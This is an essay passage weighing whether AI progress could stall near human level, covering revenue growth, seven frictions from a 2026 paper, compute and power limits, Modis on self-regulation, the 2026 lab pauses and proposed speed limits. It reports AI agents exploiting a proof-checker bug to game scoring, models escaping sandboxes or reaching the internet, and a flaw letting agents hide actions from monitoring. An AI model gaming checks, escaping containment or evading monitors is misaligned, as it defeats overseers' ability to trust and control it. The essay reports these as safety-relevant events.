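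Revenue is a better sign that customers find AI useful, and it has been growing faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, growth in the total would have sped up even if neither company's growth had. The acceleration will be easier to believe if Anthropic keeps growing tenfold a year now that it makes up so much of the total.

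World output is still growing by only a little over 3% a year. A new growth mode could still be starting, because a small, fast-growing sector would barely affect the total. The revenue figures suggest that the AI sector's own growth is holding up so far.

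## Limits, shortages and deliberate pauses

The growth of the AI sector could still end if current methods stop working, developers run short of chips, power, data or money, or people decide to stop. A limit in the methods would last until someone found better ones, a shortage until supply caught up, and a pause until someone reversed the decision.

### Seven frictions

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) examines what might slow AI's progress between human level and superintelligence. Its starting point is a system about as good as the median person at most intellectual tasks, which is a lower standard than matching a capable person at nearly all of them. Its end point is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times faster.

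They list seven frictions and the forces that might overcome each one.

| Friction | How it could slow AI | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data run out | Synthetic data, simulations, methods that learn from less |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, more efficient software and hardware |
| Neural networks | Current methods can't reach human level | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
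| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Groups of AIs, learning from direct experience |
| Evaluation | Nobody can score general ability above human level | Tests made by AI, open-ended goals such as scientific discovery |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Commercial and military competition |

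Genewein and colleagues leave open how large most of these effects are. They expect the increasing difficulty of research to slow progress only slightly, unless AI stops improving before it becomes a useful researcher.

### Why a halt exactly at human level is unlikely

They find it implausible that progress would stop exactly at human level, because human ability is not a special point on a scale of intelligence. Today's models already exceed people at some tasks and are far worse than people at others. By the time a system matched the median person at its weakest tasks, it would be well ahead at the rest. It could also read faster, hold more in memory and copy itself along with everything it had learned, and these advantages grow with computing power.

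Even if individual models stopped improving at human level, groups of them might still improve. If computing kept getting cheaper, developers could run millions of copies and divide problems among them. Progress would halt at human level only if several frictions became hard barriers at about the same point. Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI will more likely level off before human level or pass through it fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence. They have low confidence in this forecast, which sets aside the possibility of an intelligence explosion without ruling it out.

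The point about groups is the weaker part of the argument. Human groups gain from their members' different skills as well as from dividing the work, and it is unclear how much copies of one model would gain from specialising. As in AI research, greater numbers may not make up for a lack of ability. The quality of AI's work could therefore stay near human level for years while the quantity grew enormously. That would seriously weaken Bostrom's theory but barely affect Hanson's, which requires only that machines be good enough to replace workers.

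### Systems that learn from people

AI progress might slow near human level if AI systems can learn only what people already know. Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's coauthors, proposed such a limit, which he called the abstraction barrier. Models learn from text in which people have divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. They become very good at combining those concepts, but may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. Rapidly rising test scores would then show mastery of existing knowledge, and progress would slow once the models had absorbed it.

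Genewein and colleagues illustrate the worry with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that includes only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. No person living before Newton could have done so either, and scientists needed more than two centuries, new mathematics and much better instruments to get there. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, such as inventing calculus.

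AI has produced hundreds of mathematics manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. These proofs show that models can do more than repeat what people have written. Genewein and colleagues suggest, however, that in such work AI mostly explores fields people have already defined and does not create new ways of thinking. The proofs therefore do not settle Lerchner's narrower claim, though that claim sets a high standard, since most human scientists never invent a fundamental concept.

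Even a system that could form new concepts would have to wait for physical experiments to test many of them, though this would happen less often in mathematics and software.

Evaluation may be the more serious obstacle. Training needs a score that separates better work from worse, and in law, strategy or philosophy that score ultimately comes from people, who may be unable to recognise work much better than their own. Automatic scoring can instead be cheated. In a 2026 case study, Paglieri and colleagues asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

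In some areas, performance above human level can be scored reliably. Chess programs can play one another, and a sound proof checker can accept a proof that no person would have found. If evaluation is the main limit, AI could become far superhuman in mathematics and programming but stay near human level where success depends on judgement. METR's findings about judgement are consistent with this, although they cover only present systems.

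### Data, chips, power and money

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. Models can write far more text than people do, but repeatedly training models on their own unimproved output can make them worse. Training works better when a model uses extra computing to improve its answers and its successor learns from the improved versions. Practice on artificial tasks also produces new data, and it has started to use as much computing during training as learning from text does, or more. Since both methods use computing to produce data, a shortage of data becomes partly a shortage of computing.

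The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last ten years. Together, these trends have increased the computing used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year, though Epoch AI has estimated closer to fivefold. Better algorithms have also tripled efficiency each year.

Spending is the hardest of these to sustain. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is 77% more than in 2025, which is already slower than 2.5-fold growth. If their investment then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $28 trillion in 2030, nearly the present output of the United States. Not all of it pays for AI, so the companies could shift more towards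 training, but only until AI takes up the whole budget.

Chip sales have grown at a similar pace. Fortune reported in August that Nvidia's quarterly revenue, most of it from data centres, had roughly doubled in a year. Faster chips help less if memory or the connections between chips can't keep up. If a chip spends 40% of its time waiting for data, for example, faster calculation alone can never make it more than 2.5 times as fast.

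Electricity is another limit. In September, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, as the largest AI data centre in operation. If the largest training run used all of that power today, and its computation grew fivefold a year while the energy needed per calculation fell by a third each year, the largest run would need about 35 gigawatts in three years and 390 in five. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average. Longer runs would need less power at any one time, but they could not offset this growth for long.

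Suppose spending stops growing, so that training compute rises only as fast as hardware improves. If each doubling of effective computing brings the same amount of progress, the time needed for what is now a year's progress is

12 months × ln(5 × 3) / ln(c × a)

where ln is the natural logarithm, c is the yearly growth factor of training compute and a is that of algorithmic efficiency. The 5 and the 3 are their present values.

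| Case | c | a | Time for a year's progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 3 | 12 months |
| Hardware alone, algorithms unaffected | 1.5 | 3 | 22 months |
| Hardware alone, algorithms improve half as fast | 1.5 | 1.7 | 34 months |
| Hardware alone, algorithms stop improving | 1.5 | 1 | 80 months |

In the second case, progress would be a little over half as fast as today. If METR's time horizon slowed in proportion, it would double about every seven months, its average pace between 2019 and 2025, instead of every four. The third case may be more realistic, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments that need computing power. Under the definition used throughout the debate, even the second case would be a stall if it lasted, although AI would keep improving.

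Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending didn't grow, better hardware and software would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At the fourfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. These falling costs could still speed up the economy if AI systems could already do most jobs when their abilities stopped improving.

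### Modis on self-regulation

Apart from S-curves, another of Modis's arguments against runaway change is that society restrains dangerous trends without anyone planning it. In his 2012 chapter, he gives the examples of road deaths, AIDS, nuclear power and the slowdown in population growth.

Road deaths in the United States rose until the mid-1920s, when they reached about 24 a year per 100,000 people. They fluctuated around that level for about sixty years despite huge changes in the number of cars, their speed and the safety laws. Modis thinks society tolerates a certain level of deaths, demands more safety when deaths exceed it and relaxes when they fall below it. He sees Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s as one such reaction, and believes someone else would have led it if Nader had not.

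He credits "subconscious collective concern" with limiting AIDS to about 2% of American deaths before adequate drugs existed. Nuclear power spread much faster in the 1970s than coal, oil or gas had. He suggests that environmentalists were reacting to its excessively fast growth and not to the technology itself, even if they thought otherwise.

If a real mechanism holds a trend near a tolerated level, the trend should stay there when conditions change, or the mechanism should make it possible to predict when the level will move. Road deaths don't meet this test. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the rate fell from about 22 per 100,000 people in 1980 to about 12 in 2023. Modis attributes this decline to people flying instead of driving, but Americans drove roughly 40% further per person in 2023 than in 1980. The sixty stable years may have been partly a coincidence,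 because people drove more while each mile became safer, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

AIDS is even weaker evidence. In South Africa, it caused more than a third of all deaths in the mid-2000s, so societies have no general ability to hold that share near 2%. Epidemics also slow when the people most at risk have already caught the disease and others change their behaviour. That change is a kind of self-regulation, but it can come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

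Nuclear power is the best of the three cases because the steps that slowed it are visible. Accidents frightened people, opponents campaigned, governments tightened the rules, and new plants became more expensive. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, whereas Modis had expected growth to settle at a moderate pace. The case shows that people can restrain a technology, but it gives no reason to think they will do so at the right time or by the right amount.

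Modis also chose trends that had already slowed, and explained later departures with new causes such as aeroplanes and drugs. This makes the pattern hard to disprove. Even if he is right about these cases, the reactions took years or decades, so a takeoff lasting months could be over before a similar reaction had much effect.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies reacted much faster in 2026, after their own systems caused trouble. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Siegler (2026) compared the situation in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement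 to do the same.

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

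OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

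It announced this three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

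Anthropic's delay, reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), did not follow an incident. According to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), Amodei wanted stronger security and a model better aligned with human values before training began. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

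None of these pauses was a stall. Epoch's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, an industry-wide stop of six weeks would leave it 1.6 points lower than it would otherwise have been, and one of 11 days about 0.4 points lower. A pause by one company has a smaller effect on the industry because its rivals continue. A delay postpones later progress but doesn't reduce its rate unless companies keep adding delays. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public but went on to develop GPT-6.2 Astra.

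Outsiders also have little way to check the pauses. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original training date and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is sufficient. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The critic accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

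The pauses partly support Modis, since fast growth and alarming incidents did lead to restraint. But named people made these decisions for stated reasons, and training resumed once they were satisfied. Nothing suggests that AI was returning to a natural rate of growth.

### Proposals for lasting limits

A permanent rule could have a much larger effect than a pause. Amodei wants US law to require risk assessments before training, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies, and to limit the most powerful models. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the fourth of Amodei's five principles as calling for the law to set a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement.

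Under one of his proposals, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. At most four to six such generations could then fit into a year, however quickly AI did the research. A fixed waiting period would rule out Yudkowsky's example, in which each round of research takes half as long as the last and infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If each generation were at most twice as capable as the last, capability could grow at most 16- to 64-fold a year, which is very fast but only exponential.

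Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, with an exception for safety work. That would still permit 26 generations a year, far more than any company produces now. Either rule would also have to deal with companies that made many improvements, each too small to start a new waiting period.

OpenAI proposes a ceiling on AI ability. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, superintelligence could exceed human intelligence only by a set amount, which would rise as safety methods improved. Before moving to the next level, companies would have to show that people could see and understand what a model was doing. OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this differently. Unlike a shortage of chips or power, such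 a ceiling would be tied to human ability, and it could hold AI near human level for a long time if safety research failed.

Governments have so far done less than the two companies request. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a body to test models across the industry. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that in September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with them. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models.

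Without a law, a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead, and an agreement among companies to slow down together could break competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.
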